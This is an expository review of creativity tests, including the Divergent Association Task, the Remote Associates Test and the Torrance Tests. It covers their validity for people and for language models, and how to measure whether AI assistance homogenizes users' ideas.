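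The Remote Associates Test presents three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and the test-taker must find a single word that goes with all of them ("cheese"). The score is the number of correct answers. Psychologists call this kind of problem-solving convergent thinking because each item has one solution. Everyone with a perfect score has given the same answers, so the test doesn't measure the variety of ideas in a group.

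Olson and colleagues designed the Divergent Association Task to be faster and easier to score than the older tests. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. People may not use names or technical terms, and most finish in about a minute and a half. Software keeps the first seven valid words, which allows for a few misspellings, and calculates

$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\right)$$

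Here $w_i$ is the embedding of word $i$ and $n$ is 7. The score is 100 times one minus the mean pairwise similarity used in the measures of collective diversity, but here the similarity is between one person's words instead of many people's ideas. A list of body parts (arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body) scores 50, the average person scores about 78, and "hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scores 95. If a hundred people wrote that last list, each would still score 95.

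In Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, people make something instead of solving puzzles, and experts in the field independently rate it. According to *trouble with creativity*, some psychologists call this the "gold standard" because experts judge actual work, much as people do outside the laboratory. In *Relationships among creativity indices* (Ishiguro, Sato and colleagues, 2022), 88 Japanese undergraduates had half an hour to make paper cutouts on the themes "heart" and "the circus". Five art experts rated the cutouts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty and use of color. Their agreement was 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

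The method failed for haiku written by the same students. Agreement among the five experts on haiku and language was below 0.20, so Ishiguro and colleagues dropped those ratings. Another limitation is that the experts rated the pieces relative to one another, so a piece rated 4 in one study may be rated 3 in a study with better artists.

### Do high scorers achieve more?

The best-known evidence for the Torrance Tests comes from Minnesota schoolchildren who took them in the late 1950s and reported on their lives decades later. The table shows the range of correlations between their scores and later creative achievements. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

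| Who took the test | Years until follow-up | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| High school students | 7 | 0.34 to 0.48 |
| Elementary school pupils | 22 | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Elementary school pupils | 40 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Elementary school pupils | 50 | 0.20 to 0.29 |

The rows are not quite comparable, because the studies used different definitions of achievement and the 40-year range also includes the correlation for IQ. Still, it is impressive that a short test taken in childhood predicts anything half a century later. Warne, Golightly and Black (2022), in *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, note that IQ had a slightly negative correlation with achievement in the 50-year study by Mark Runco and colleagues. Jonathan Plucker, another defender of the tests, had earlier reanalyzed Torrance's data and found that divergent thinking predicted creative achievement much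 better than intelligence did.

However, after 50 years the scores predicted only personal achievements, and did not clearly predict public ones, which other people recognize. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues argue that everyday creativity is a more reasonable standard for people in their sixties. One of them, Bonnie Cramond, also co-authored the 40- and 50-year studies. Their standard seems fair for most people, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the tests to identify future inventors or novelists.

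John Baer argues the critics' side of a formal debate in *How Divergent Thinking Tests Mislead Us* (2011). He objects that Torrance's participants reported their own achievements. The questionnaires asked them to list accomplishments and aspirations, just as the tests had asked them to list ideas, so someone who readily writes a lot for an examiner would do well on both. Expert judges rated the achievements in the 22-year study, but they presumably relied on what the participants had told them.

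Plucker's reanalysis gives this objection some support. Verbal scores predicted achievement strongly, but figural scores did not. Plucker suggested that the achievement checklists might favor people with a talent for language.

Baer prefers to compare test scores with creative work that experts have rated. When he did this with 50 eighth-graders, their scores for unusual uses correlated at 0.34 with the creativity of their stories. For poems, math word problems and equations, the correlations were all between -0.19 and 0.19. In Ki-Soon Han's study of 109 children, no combination of six divergent thinking scores predicted any of three kinds of creative performance. But Ishiguro and colleagues found that students with higher divergent thinking scores made cutouts that experts rated higher.

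These studies are too small to decide the matter. If the true correlation were 0.20, a study would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a study of 109 would miss it nearly half the time. Baer accepts that his study was small and calls for larger ones that compare the tests with performance in several fields.

Studies of self-reported creative achievement have larger samples. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses that found correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 between divergent thinking and self-reported achievement. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) combined 30 studies and found a correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement. Outside Torrance's sample, then, divergent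 thinking tests seem to predict creative achievement about as well as IQ tests do, or slightly better.

The defenders' main reply to such low figures is that the tests measure potential. Torrance said that high scores would not guarantee creative behavior, which also takes motivation, skill and opportunity. This is reasonable, since a child with good ideas may never get the time or money to pursue them. But it also makes the tests hard to evaluate, because we would expect both good and poor tests of potential to correlate weakly with achievement.

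### What a correlation of 0.20 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that a linear prediction from the other explains. That share is 4% for a correlation of 0.20 and about 8% for 0.29. The rest of the variation in achievement comes from other factors, including luck and measurement error.

To see what this means for individuals, suppose that scores and achievement both follow bell curves and pick two people at random. The probability that the one with the higher score also has the higher achievement is

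$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

If test scores correlate with later achievement at $r = 0.20$, the higher scorer of two children will also be the higher achiever about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A child who scores in the top tenth has about a 17% chance of being in the top tenth for achievement, instead of 10%. A gifted program that admitted only the top tenth of scorers would therefore miss about 83% of the future top achievers.

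The 4% doesn't mean that divergent thinking makes up only 4% of creativity. Both measures contain random error, which lowers the correlation between them. Yörük and Sen, in *A Reliability Generalization Meta-Analysis of the Creative Achievement Questionnaire*, estimate the reliability of a widely used achievement questionnaire at 0.765, where 1 would mean no random error. If the test has a reliability of 0.70, a typical figure for the Alternative Uses Task, the correlation without these errors would be

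$$\frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.765}} \approx 0.27$$

That corresponds to about 7% of the variance, which is still small. The correction also can't fix a questionnaire that consistently measures the wrong thing, such as willingness to boast.

### The Divergent Association Task's indirect evidence

The evidence for the Divergent Association Task is less direct, because Olson and colleagues mainly compared it with other tests. Among 57 students who had followed the instructions closely, it correlated with both originality (0.50) and flexibility (0.51) on the Alternative Uses Task. With all the students included, both correlations fell to between 0.32 and 0.35. In a preregistered study that asked for only one use for each of two objects, the correlation with originality was 0.13. Olson and colleagues attribute this low figure to the shortened task. That explanation is plausible because two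 answers give a very imprecise score.

They point out that their test generally agrees with the established tests at least as well as those tests agree with each other. That is true, but partly because the established tests agree so little. Originality on the Alternative Uses Task, for instance, correlated at only 0.09 to 0.21 with a test that asks for a word linking two others.

It is tempting to reason that the Divergent Association Task predicts the Alternative Uses Task, which predicts achievement, so the Divergent Association Task must predict achievement. Correlations don't work like that. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two tests and $r_{23}$ is the correlation between the second test and achievement, then the correlation between the first test and achievement can lie anywhere in the range

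$$r_{12}\,r_{23} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}$$

Given correlations of 0.32 and 0.20, the correlation between the new test and achievement could be anywhere from −0.86 to 0.99, so we can infer almost nothing about it from these figures alone. If the new test were related to achievement only through what it shares with the old one, the correlation would be 0.32 × 0.20, or about 0.06. Olson and colleagues suggest that future studies compare their test with real-world creative achievement, among other things.

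The test also measures originality better than usefulness, as they acknowledge. People can raise their scores by deliberately choosing rare words, and Schapiro and colleagues found that even a simple program that keeps picking distant words outscores the average person.

### More answers, more originality

People who list more ideas usually get higher originality scores even if their ideas are no better. Suppose one in five of each person's answers is rare enough to earn three points, and the rest earn nothing. Someone who gives five answers will score 3 on average, and someone who gives 15 will score 9. Among the students in Olson and colleagues' larger sample, fluency (the number of ideas) and originality correlated at 0.63. Baer cites the psychologist Nathan Kogan's view that fluency dominates the Torrance scores so much that one can safely ignore the other scores.

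Researchers can divide the total by the number of answers, as *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials* did with uses for a pen. But averaging penalizes people who add less original answers. Under the rubber band scoring above, someone who suggests only dental floss averages 3, while someone who also suggests a tourniquet and string averages 2. One advantage of the Divergent Association Task is that it uses a fixed number of answers, which avoids both problems.

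This matters for AI experiments because a chatbot makes it easy to produce a long list. In the week-long experiment in which students used ChatGPT for five days, the researchers added up the novelty ratings of each student's ideas, so longer lists could partly explain the ChatGPT group's large advantage.

Fluency may still be worth measuring for its own sake. *Creativity in the Advertisement Domain*, a study of advertising professionals, found that creative achievement correlated at 0.35 with the number of ideas people listed and at almost zero with the originality of those ideas. Perhaps people who have many ideas do better because they can discard most of them, though a modest study of one profession can't establish that.

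### Rare compared with whom?

Rarity scores depend on who else takes the test. In a sample of 50, an answer that nobody else gives comes from 2% of people, so it can earn at most two points under Olson and colleagues' rule. In a sample of 285, a unique answer would earn three. Thresholds also differ between tests. An answer from 6% of people earns one point under that rule but none on the Japanese test that Ishiguro and colleagues used.

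Scoring answers against a fixed list of common ones, as the Torrance Tests do, keeps scores from depending on sample size, but the lists go out of date. Olson and colleagues give the example of using a paper clip to change a smartphone's SIM card, which went from a rare answer to one of the most common in a decade. Answers also vary between cultures and occupations. A bricklayer will probably think of different uses for a brick than a lawyer will. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues reply that the publishers of the Torrance Tests prepare separate norms for different cultures and update them every ten years.

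A list of original answers can become outdated in much less than ten years, because a new chatbot can reach millions of people in a few months. If it suggests a miniature planter to all of them, that answer will still earn a point for originality on a list from before its release. Scoring originality against a sample of answers is therefore an advantage for research on homogenization, provided that the sample is large and recent.

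Language is another obstacle. In Olson and colleagues' largest study of the Divergent Association Task, which included people from 98 countries, age, gender, country and multilingualism together explained only 1% of the variation in scores. But everyone took the test in English, and more than half were Australian. *S-DAT* (2025) describes a multilingual scoring system that replaces the original English embeddings. Its validation reuses Olson and colleagues' data, so it shows that the new scores resemble the old ones but adds no evidence that either measures creativity.

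### What people think the examiner wants

Scores also change with the instructions. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) describes an experiment in which people saw a noun and answered with a related verb. When told to "think creatively", they gave verbs that were much further from the noun in meaning. A two-word instruction can't have changed their ability, so a test partly measures how people interpret the task.

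In another experiment, Heinen and Johnson asked some people for common answers, others for creative ones and others for random ones. Random answers were the furthest from the prompt, common answers were the closest, and creative answers fell in between. So distance is a sign of creativity only up to a point. People trying to be creative seem to avoid answers that make no sense, and a score based on distance alone would rate them below people who give such answers.

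A researcher can deal with much of this by giving everyone identical instructions. Telling everyone to be creative probably also makes the scores more meaningful, because people no longer have to guess whether the examiner wants many ideas or good ones. But studies become harder to compare when their instructions differ. Olson and colleagues asked for "as many (and varied) uses as you can", whereas Beaty and Johnson's participants were told to put quality before quantity.

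Coaching is a more serious problem when the test result has consequences. Baer argues that a child could double their score on the verbal Torrance test by spending five minutes learning the scoring rules, and that nobody would tolerate an IQ test with this weakness. He gives no experimental evidence for the exact figure, but a child who knew that the examiner counts answers and categories would have an advantage.

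### One ability or several?

Children's scores on the verbal and figural forms of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are weakly correlated. Torrance found a correlation of 0.06, and a later study of Turkish seventh-graders found correlations of 0.18 for originality and 0.33 for fluency. If creativity were a single ability, as the tests' name suggests, children who did well on one form would usually do well on the other. Baer remarks that if two IQ tests were correlated this weakly, nobody would claim that both measured general intelligence.

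The tests' defenders accept the figures but interpret them differently. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues say that the two forms measure different creative abilities, and recommend giving both and looking at each child's scores separately. Torrance also discouraged the use of an overall score. This answers Baer's objection to the tests themselves, but not his objection to how people use them, since schools often select children by the overall score.

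Different kinds of creativity tests also don't agree well with each other. *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* reports 18 correlations between a divergent thinking test and a test of creative problem solving. Sixteen were not statistically significant, and the other two were 0.17 and 0.18.

Baer thinks creativity resembles expertise. Nobody is an expert in everything, and a gifted poet has no particular advantage as a chemist. He says that when researchers measure people's actual creative work in several fields, the correlations between fields tend to be near zero. Beaty and Johnson argue instead that tests such as the Alternative Uses Task measure an ability that may support creative work in many areas. But they cite Zeng, Proctor and Salvendy among those who disagree.

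Baer gives the example of a flawed study, "Genes for Psychosis and Creativity". Three of its four measures of creativity were scores from a single Torrance task, which asks people to imagine the consequences of an unlikely event. The findings may hold for that task, but the title implies that they apply to creativity in general, including that of poets, chemists and cooks. Headlines about AI and creativity are open to the same criticism when they are based on a test that asks for uses for a brick.

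Statistical analysis hasn't settled how many abilities the tests measure. Several studies of the Torrance Tests found two underlying factors, one involving many unusual ideas and the other involving detail and abstract titles. These factors don't match the scores the tests report. Warne and colleagues specified nine possible factor structures in advance, then gave people the verbal and figural Torrance forms and an intelligence test. None of the structures fitted the data well. The figural form may not measure any single coherent thing, which would explain why every model that included it fitted poorly.

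Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 849 correlations between the two from 112 studies and found an average of 0.25 after correcting for random error. This is low enough to suggest that divergent thinking tests don't simply measure intelligence.

### Scoring by software

Human scoring is slow, and raters who judge thousands of answers get tired and disagree. Software can replace them in two main ways.

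The older method measures semantic distance, which is how far an answer's embedding is from that of the object or prompt. "Hammer" and "nail" often appear in the same contexts, so they are close together, while "hammer" and "tissue" are further apart. Beaty and Johnson's free program, SemDis, combines several such measures so the result depends less on the quirks of any one collection of text.

Semantic distance works best with single words. According to Beaty and Johnson, the evidence is more mixed for longer answers, such as those on the Alternative Uses Task. A common way of combining the words in an answer gives people lower scores for adding detail. Olson and colleagues observe that, as uses for a magazine, "do a collage" and "cut out pieces to glue to a poster for a collage" get different scores. Many programs also ignore word order, so they can't distinguish using a pen to "break a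 record" from using it to "record a break".

The newer method is to train a language model to predict human ratings, using answers that people have already rated. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that one such program, Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence, reached a correlation of 0.81 with human raters, which is high for this field. For comparison, the originality scores of Olson and colleagues' two human scorers, who followed a written rule, correlated at 0.64 to 0.89.

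But agreement with raters is only as valuable as the raters' judgment. A program that learns from people who overrate a rich vocabulary will overrate it too, and Moon and colleagues' work on admissions essays suggests that raters do this. The 0.81 is also not evidence about achievement. Replacing tired undergraduates with a program should remove some random error, but it resolves none of the doubts about the tests themselves.

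Both methods also usually score each answer separately, so even a very accurate program can't show whether AI has narrowed a pool of ideas.

### Ranking people and comparing groups

An experimenter needs only an accurate average for each group, and random errors largely cancel out in an average. A creativity test can therefore be good enough for an experiment even if it is far too imprecise for a school selecting pupils, which needs an accurate score for each child.

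The Divergent Association Task illustrates the difference. When 50 people took it twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was 0.73. The standard deviation in Olson and colleagues' first sample was 6.35 points, so the typical error in one person's score is about

$$6.35 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.73} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

The test's 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points either way. Most people score between 65 and 90, and someone who scores 78 might have a true score of 72 or 84. If researchers split people at the median into high and low scorers, about 24% will switch groups on a retest, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. When experimenters use this test to find out who benefits most from AI, as Doshi and Hauser did, these errors will tend to make the difference between high and low scorers look smaller than it is.

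Now suppose that an experimenter randomly assigns 400 people to two equal groups and gives one of them some kind of training. The standard error of the difference between the groups' averages is

$$6.35 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.64 \text{ points}$$

A difference of two points would stand out, although it is smaller than the typical error in a single person's score. Using more items reduces the error further. Beaty and Johnson cite work by Baptiste Barbot, a critic of the usual methods, which found that the number of uses people list for one object often correlates at only 0.3 to 0.4 with the number they list for another. Other studies found correlations of 0.57 to 0.71. Even with a correlation of 0.35, an average over five objects would have a reliability of about 0.73.

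A larger sample doesn't remove errors that affect one whole group. If creativity training teaches people to list more answers, their originality totals will rise however many people take part. Haase, Hanel and Gronau combined 332 results on methods of enhancing creativity and found an average effect size of 0.53, which would put the typical participant above about 70% of the control group. That gain may combine real improvement with practice at the kind of task on the test. Sio, who led a meta-analysis of 169 creativity training studies, warns that earlier meta-analyses overlooked publication bias and poor study quality, which could also have inflated their averages.

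Experiments on AI assistance often study ideas rather than the ability of the people who produce them. Azad and Baten, for example, compared uses for a shoe. The task's low correlations with lifetime achievement are no objection to using it in this way. It does matter whether AI affects stories, advertisements or research plans in the same way as it affects uses for a shoe. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that homogenization is stronger in more restrictive tasks, which is a reason to doubt that the effect will be the same size in other kinds of work, even if its direction is the same.

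## Do creativity tests work on AI systems?

Language models now outscore the average person on most tests of divergent thinking. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, put the advantage at roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations in most comparisons, although the highest-scoring people still beat the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024), using data from 100,000 people, also found that some models beat the human average on the Divergent Association Task, in which test-takers name ten unrelated nouns.

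Whether such scores show creativity depends on the tests' construct validity, or how well they measure what they are meant to measure. A test can be more valid for people than for machines. Schapiro and colleagues give the example of the digit span test, in which people repeat back a string of numbers. It is useful in human intelligence tests because working memory limits human thinking. A computer would get a perfect score, but this would reveal little about its intelligence because memory isn't what limits a computer.

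### High scores without creative work

Creativity tests also rely on human limits. The Divergent Association Task gives people four minutes to come up with words that are far apart in meaning, without help. They have to keep several words in mind while searching for another that is far from all of them. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) point out that this is hard for people but easy for a language model, because everything it has written so far remains in its input.

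Models have probably also seen many of the test items. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) reports that GPT-3 sometimes copied answers from psychology journals and test manuals. "Cottage, swiss, cake" is a standard Remote Associates item, and many papers print it with its answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave it to GPT-5-mini, the model answered "cheese", but it could have either worked out the association or recalled the answer.

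The Divergent Association Task has no answer key to memorize, but a very simple program can beat it. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000. It then finds the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to the words chosen so far, adds it, and repeats. This is called a greedy algorithm because it takes the best available option at each step without planning ahead. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people. (The human figure comes from one set of word embeddings and the other two from an average of three, so the comparison with people is approximate.)

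Even randomly chosen words score well on the test. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew 500 random lists of nouns from a large lexical database and scored them with a newer encoder, because the original embeddings tend to inflate the scores of rare words. No family of models beat the random lists at any temperature. Most families also scored higher when the researchers named the test and told the models to maximize their score, which suggests that the models had some information about how the test works.

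The test can still be useful for people despite these results. Nobody can search 42,000 nouns in their head, so a person with a high score has probably made some distant associations. A language model's high score could come from a memorized list of unrelated words, an internal process like the greedy algorithm, or a general capacity to connect distant ideas. Schapiro and colleagues argue that only this general capacity should carry over to creative work, so they checked whether models that score well on the tests also do better creative work.

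### Do high-scoring models write better?

Schapiro and colleagues gave 55 models from ten developers four tests: the Divergent Association Task, Nakajima and colleagues' variation on it that also requires relevance, the Remote Associates Test, and Qiu and Hu's association chains. In the association chain test, a model starts from a word such as "rock" and writes 20 words, each suggested by the one before ("stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass"). Chains score higher when they move further from their earlier words.

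They compared the results with seven benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for ranking models. Arena, EQ-Bench and Mazur cover creative writing. On Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers, while EQ-Bench and Mazur use LLM judges, language models that score texts in place of human raters. Hivemind and NoveltyBench measure how varied a model's repeated answers are. On Kombine, models connect unrelated things and invent new concepts from them, and on LiveIdeaBench they propose a research idea from a single keyword.

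More capable models tend to do better at almost everything, so a test could predict good writing without measuring anything specific to creativity. The Arena writing scores, for example, correlate at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam of general knowledge and reasoning. Schapiro and colleagues therefore report two figures. They call a test's plain correlation with a benchmark its validity, and the correlation left after removing what MMLU-Pro predicts about the benchmark its specificity:

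$$\text{specificity} = \frac{v - aR}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

Here $v$ is the validity, $a$ is the test's correlation with MMLU-Pro, and $R$ is the benchmark's correlation with MMLU-Pro. A hypothetical test that correlates at 0.6 with the Arena scores and at 0.7 with MMLU-Pro has a specificity of about −0.02, so it adds nothing to MMLU-Pro. If it correlated with MMLU-Pro at only 0.3, its specificity would be 0.69. A test that ranked models exactly as Arena does would have a specificity of just 0.49, because general capability already explains most of that ranking.

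The table gives validity, then specificity.

| Benchmark | Divergent Association Task | Association chains | Remote Associates Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (writing) | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.62, 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench (writing) | 0.76, 0.53 | 0.71, 0.30 | 0.44, 0.08 |
| Mazur (writing) | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.76, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.28 |
| Hivemind (variety) | 0.30, −0.01 | −0.05, 0.07 | −0.24, −0.12 |
| NoveltyBench (variety) | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.10, 0.17 | −0.02, −0.01 |
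| Kombine (new combinations) | 0.69, 0.32 | 0.70, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench (research ideas) | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.07 |

The Remote Associates Test seems to predict writing fairly well, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for general capability. This makes sense because each item has one correct answer, and knowing many common phrases helps in finding it.

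The Divergent Association Task was the best predictor of creative writing, and the only test with significant specificity on all three writing benchmarks. That is better than one would expect given the greedy algorithm. But the result depends on averaging three sets of embeddings. With the test's original embeddings, its specificity was significant only on Mazur, and fell to 0.29 on Arena and 0.31 on EQ-Bench.

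Vocabulary could also explain part of the correlation. Unusual nouns raise the test score, and they would raise the writing scores too if LLM judges overrate a rich vocabulary, as Moon and colleagues' work suggests human raters do. The test's validity was lowest on Arena, where people vote, which fits this explanation, but Arena differs from the other two benchmarks in many other ways.

### The same good list forty times

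None of the tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers were, although one of them consists of naming words that are as different as possible. However, a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected, because the variety benchmarks covered only 25 and 27 of the models. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.62. The true uncertainty is even larger because many of the models come from the same few companies.

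The models' word lists are more convincing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average score on the Divergent Association Task, but "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists. The 40 lists contained 400 words in total, but only 98 different ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth, put "justice" in all 40 of its lists. Raising the temperature to 2.0 didn't help, since GPT-5.4 then used "quasar" in every list.

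A model can score high without much repetition across its lists. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th of the 55 models and used 351 different words in its 40 lists. Its most common word, "galaxy", appeared in only seven of them.

Schapiro and colleagues use the term "jagged creativity" for the mismatch, in which a model can produce one answer that connects distant ideas but not many different answers. Training seems to contribute to it. They compared five base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. With this training, the average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 351 to 15, and "apple" appeared in every list. This agrees with Padmakumar and He's comparison of GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

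The test score doesn't measure repetition between lists. That hardly matters for a person, who usually takes the test once. But a chatbot answers the same question for many people, so when it repeats an answer, different people get the same idea.

### Would it help to use different chatbots?

Even if one model keeps repeating itself, people might still have varied ideas if they all used different models. Wenger and Kenett tested this with 22 models and 102 people in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), published in a journal in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The models and people listed uses for five objects, such as a fork and a pair of pants, and took the Divergent Association Task. They also did the Forward Flow task, in which they started from a word such as "candle" and wrote the next word that came to mind, up to 20 times.

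Both halves of the table show average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity), so higher numbers mean more originality or variety. To measure variety, Wenger and Kenett used only seven models, each from a different developer, because closely related models could make the group look less varied.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variety, models | Variety, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
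| Alternative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |

The models' individual answers were slightly more original than people's on the alternative uses test and clearly more original on the Divergent Association Task, but people did better on Forward Flow. People's answers varied far more than the models' on every test, with effect sizes from 1.4 to 2.2. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a much smaller average effect, 0.334, for people who work with AI, presumably because those people still contribute their own ideas.

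Some of the gap on alternative uses may come from format. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still large. Asking models to be as "novel, original, and bold as possible" and promising $200 for the top score raised variety from 0.459 to 0.576, still well short of the human figure.

Wenger and Kenett also told the models to give answers that were "unoriginal, bland, and soulless". The models still scored 0.702 for originality on alternative uses, no worse than people who were doing their best. Software computed these scores from distances between words, and a score that can't distinguish deliberately dull answers from ordinary human ones is a poor measure of creativity. Human raters might not make the same mistake.

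People recruited online for the human side of the comparison may secretly use chatbots. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 of their original 114 participants for suspiciously fast answers or failed attention checks, but someone who used a chatbot without rushing and paid attention would pass both checks. They also compared their data with tests that people had taken in person before chatbots were common. The earlier participants' answers were more varied on the alternative uses test and less varied on the other two, so there is no clear sign of contamination. Any hidden AI use would probably have made the human answers more alike, making the gap between people and AI systems look smaller than it is.

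These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared several generations of models on 25 measures and found that between 2024 and 2026, responses from the same model became more similar, but responses from different models did not. Current models still say similar things, though often in different words. Switching chatbots may therefore vary people's phrasing more than their ideas.

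### Adding relevance to the test

Random nouns score well on the Divergent Association Task because the words don't have to be relevant to anything. Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed a version, the Conditional Divergent Association Task, in which test-takers name ten nouns that are related to a cue word but as different from each other as possible. For "unity", the answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion".

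The scoring has two steps. Software first measures how close each noun's embedding is to the cue's embedding, and a model qualifies only if its nouns are significantly closer to the cues than random nouns are. Its score is then the average distance between its nouns, as on the original test. The first step rules out random lists, which could win on the original test.

However, this requirement is easy to meet. With 539 cues, even a weak tendency to choose related words would be statistically significant, and every model Nakajima and colleagues tested qualified. The ranking therefore depended entirely on how different the nouns were from one another. Smaller, cheaper models often ranked highest, while larger ones chose nouns that were more relevant but less varied. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and safety makes models more conservative, but the smaller models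 may also just be worse at sticking to the cue, which would raise their scores.

The human comparison consists of 99 lists from 11 people, which is a small sample for judging how people score on the test. The new test also hasn't been shown to predict creative work so far. In Schapiro and colleagues' study, its score had no significant correlation with any of the seven benchmarks. The relevance measure alone did better, correlating at 0.50 with Arena and 0.58 with Kombine, although much of that reflected general capability.

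A programmer could also adapt the greedy algorithm to the new test just by removing every noun that is too far from the cue before running the search. Adding relevance brings the test closer to the standard definition of creativity, but the test still doesn't show how a model reached its score.

### Are the old tests too easy?

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that the traditional creativity tests are saturated, meaning that most test-takers score too high for the tests to tell them apart. On 212 Remote Associates items, accuracy rose from 48% for GPT-4.1-mini to 86% for the newer GPT-5-mini. In Schapiro and colleagues' shorter version, four models each got 29 of the 30 items right, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

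The evidence of a ceiling is weaker for the other tests. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini scored about the same on alternative uses (0.81 and 0.80) and on the Divergent Association Task (0.84 and 0.82), but similar scores from two models don't prove that a test has reached its ceiling. Across Schapiro and colleagues' 55 models, average scores on the Divergent Association Task ranged from about 76 to 92, and the greedy algorithm scored higher still. Gains may be slowing, though. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* found that larger models scored higher on word association and writing tasks, but the gains shrank as size increased.

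Wadhwa and colleagues propose a harder benchmark, CREATE, in which a model lists as many connections as it can between two real people or things. One question is how to connect the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar with a member of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. False connections get no credit, and vague ones, such as having attended a university that also employs a member, get little. A model scores higher by listing many specific connections that differ from each other.

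This makes it harder to score well with random or memorized answers, but it still measures only the variety within one model's list. When Wadhwa and colleagues compared good connections across models, most were nearly identical to one that another model had found. For GPT-5, the average distance to the closest match was 0.02, where 0 means identical. Some overlap is inevitable because questions of fact have a limited number of good answers, but even a difficult benchmark may not show whether different users would get different ideas.

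### When a person takes the test with AI

A person taking a creativity test online can have a chatbot answer it. Suppose Ana scores 72 and Ben scores 84 on the Divergent Association Task without help. They then retake it by pasting the instructions into GPT-5.4 and submitting whatever it writes. Each will score about 92, the model's average, and the 12-point difference between them will disappear because the test is now measuring GPT-5.4.

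A score of 92 is about two standard deviations above the human average, which would put both Ana and Ben in roughly the top 2% of people. If 40 people did the same, they would all look exceptionally creative, even though about 39 of them would have written "quasar".

Most people do more than paste the model's answer. Ana might ask for 50 nouns, throw out the dull ones and add a few of her own. Her score would then depend on the model, her own ability to think of words, and how well she directs the model and chooses from its output. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers could estimate her contribution by comparing her score with the model's own score and with the scores of other people using the same model.

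Skill at working with AI is worth measuring, and an employer might care about little else. But psychologists didn't design the tests to measure it, and the test norms don't apply to it because they come from people working alone. Each model update would also change the score, even if Ana stayed the same.

To measure Ana's own creativity, researchers have to test her without AI, as Doshi and Hauser tested their writers before giving any of them access to GPT-4. To find out whether AI has changed someone's ability, they have to test that person without AI both before and after a period of use. They also need a comparison group that works without AI in between, because people can improve just by taking a test twice. The week-long experiment with students followed this design.

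The Divergent Association Task is a bad choice for such a retest. Its instructions never change, so someone who has watched a chatbot answer it can remember "quasar" and reuse it. Her score would rise even though she had learned only a few good answers. Asking her to list uses for a new object would be a better test, especially if researchers also compared her answers with other participants'.

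## Can an AI system's effect on its users' ideas be tested before release?

Retesting someone like Ana takes weeks, and the developer of her chatbot may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Developers would rather know before release whether a new model is likely to narrow its users' ideas. Researchers can already check how often a model repeats itself, whether its answers are less varied than people's, and whether it takes over the thinking of a simulated user. These tests are quick and cheap because they involve no real users. For the same reason, they can only predict how a model will affect people's ideas, and researchers did not check those predictions in the studies behind the tests.

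### How often a model repeats itself

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question many times and count the different answers. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 models. It sampled ten answers from each model to each of 1,100 requests that have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle" or "List a capital city in Africa".

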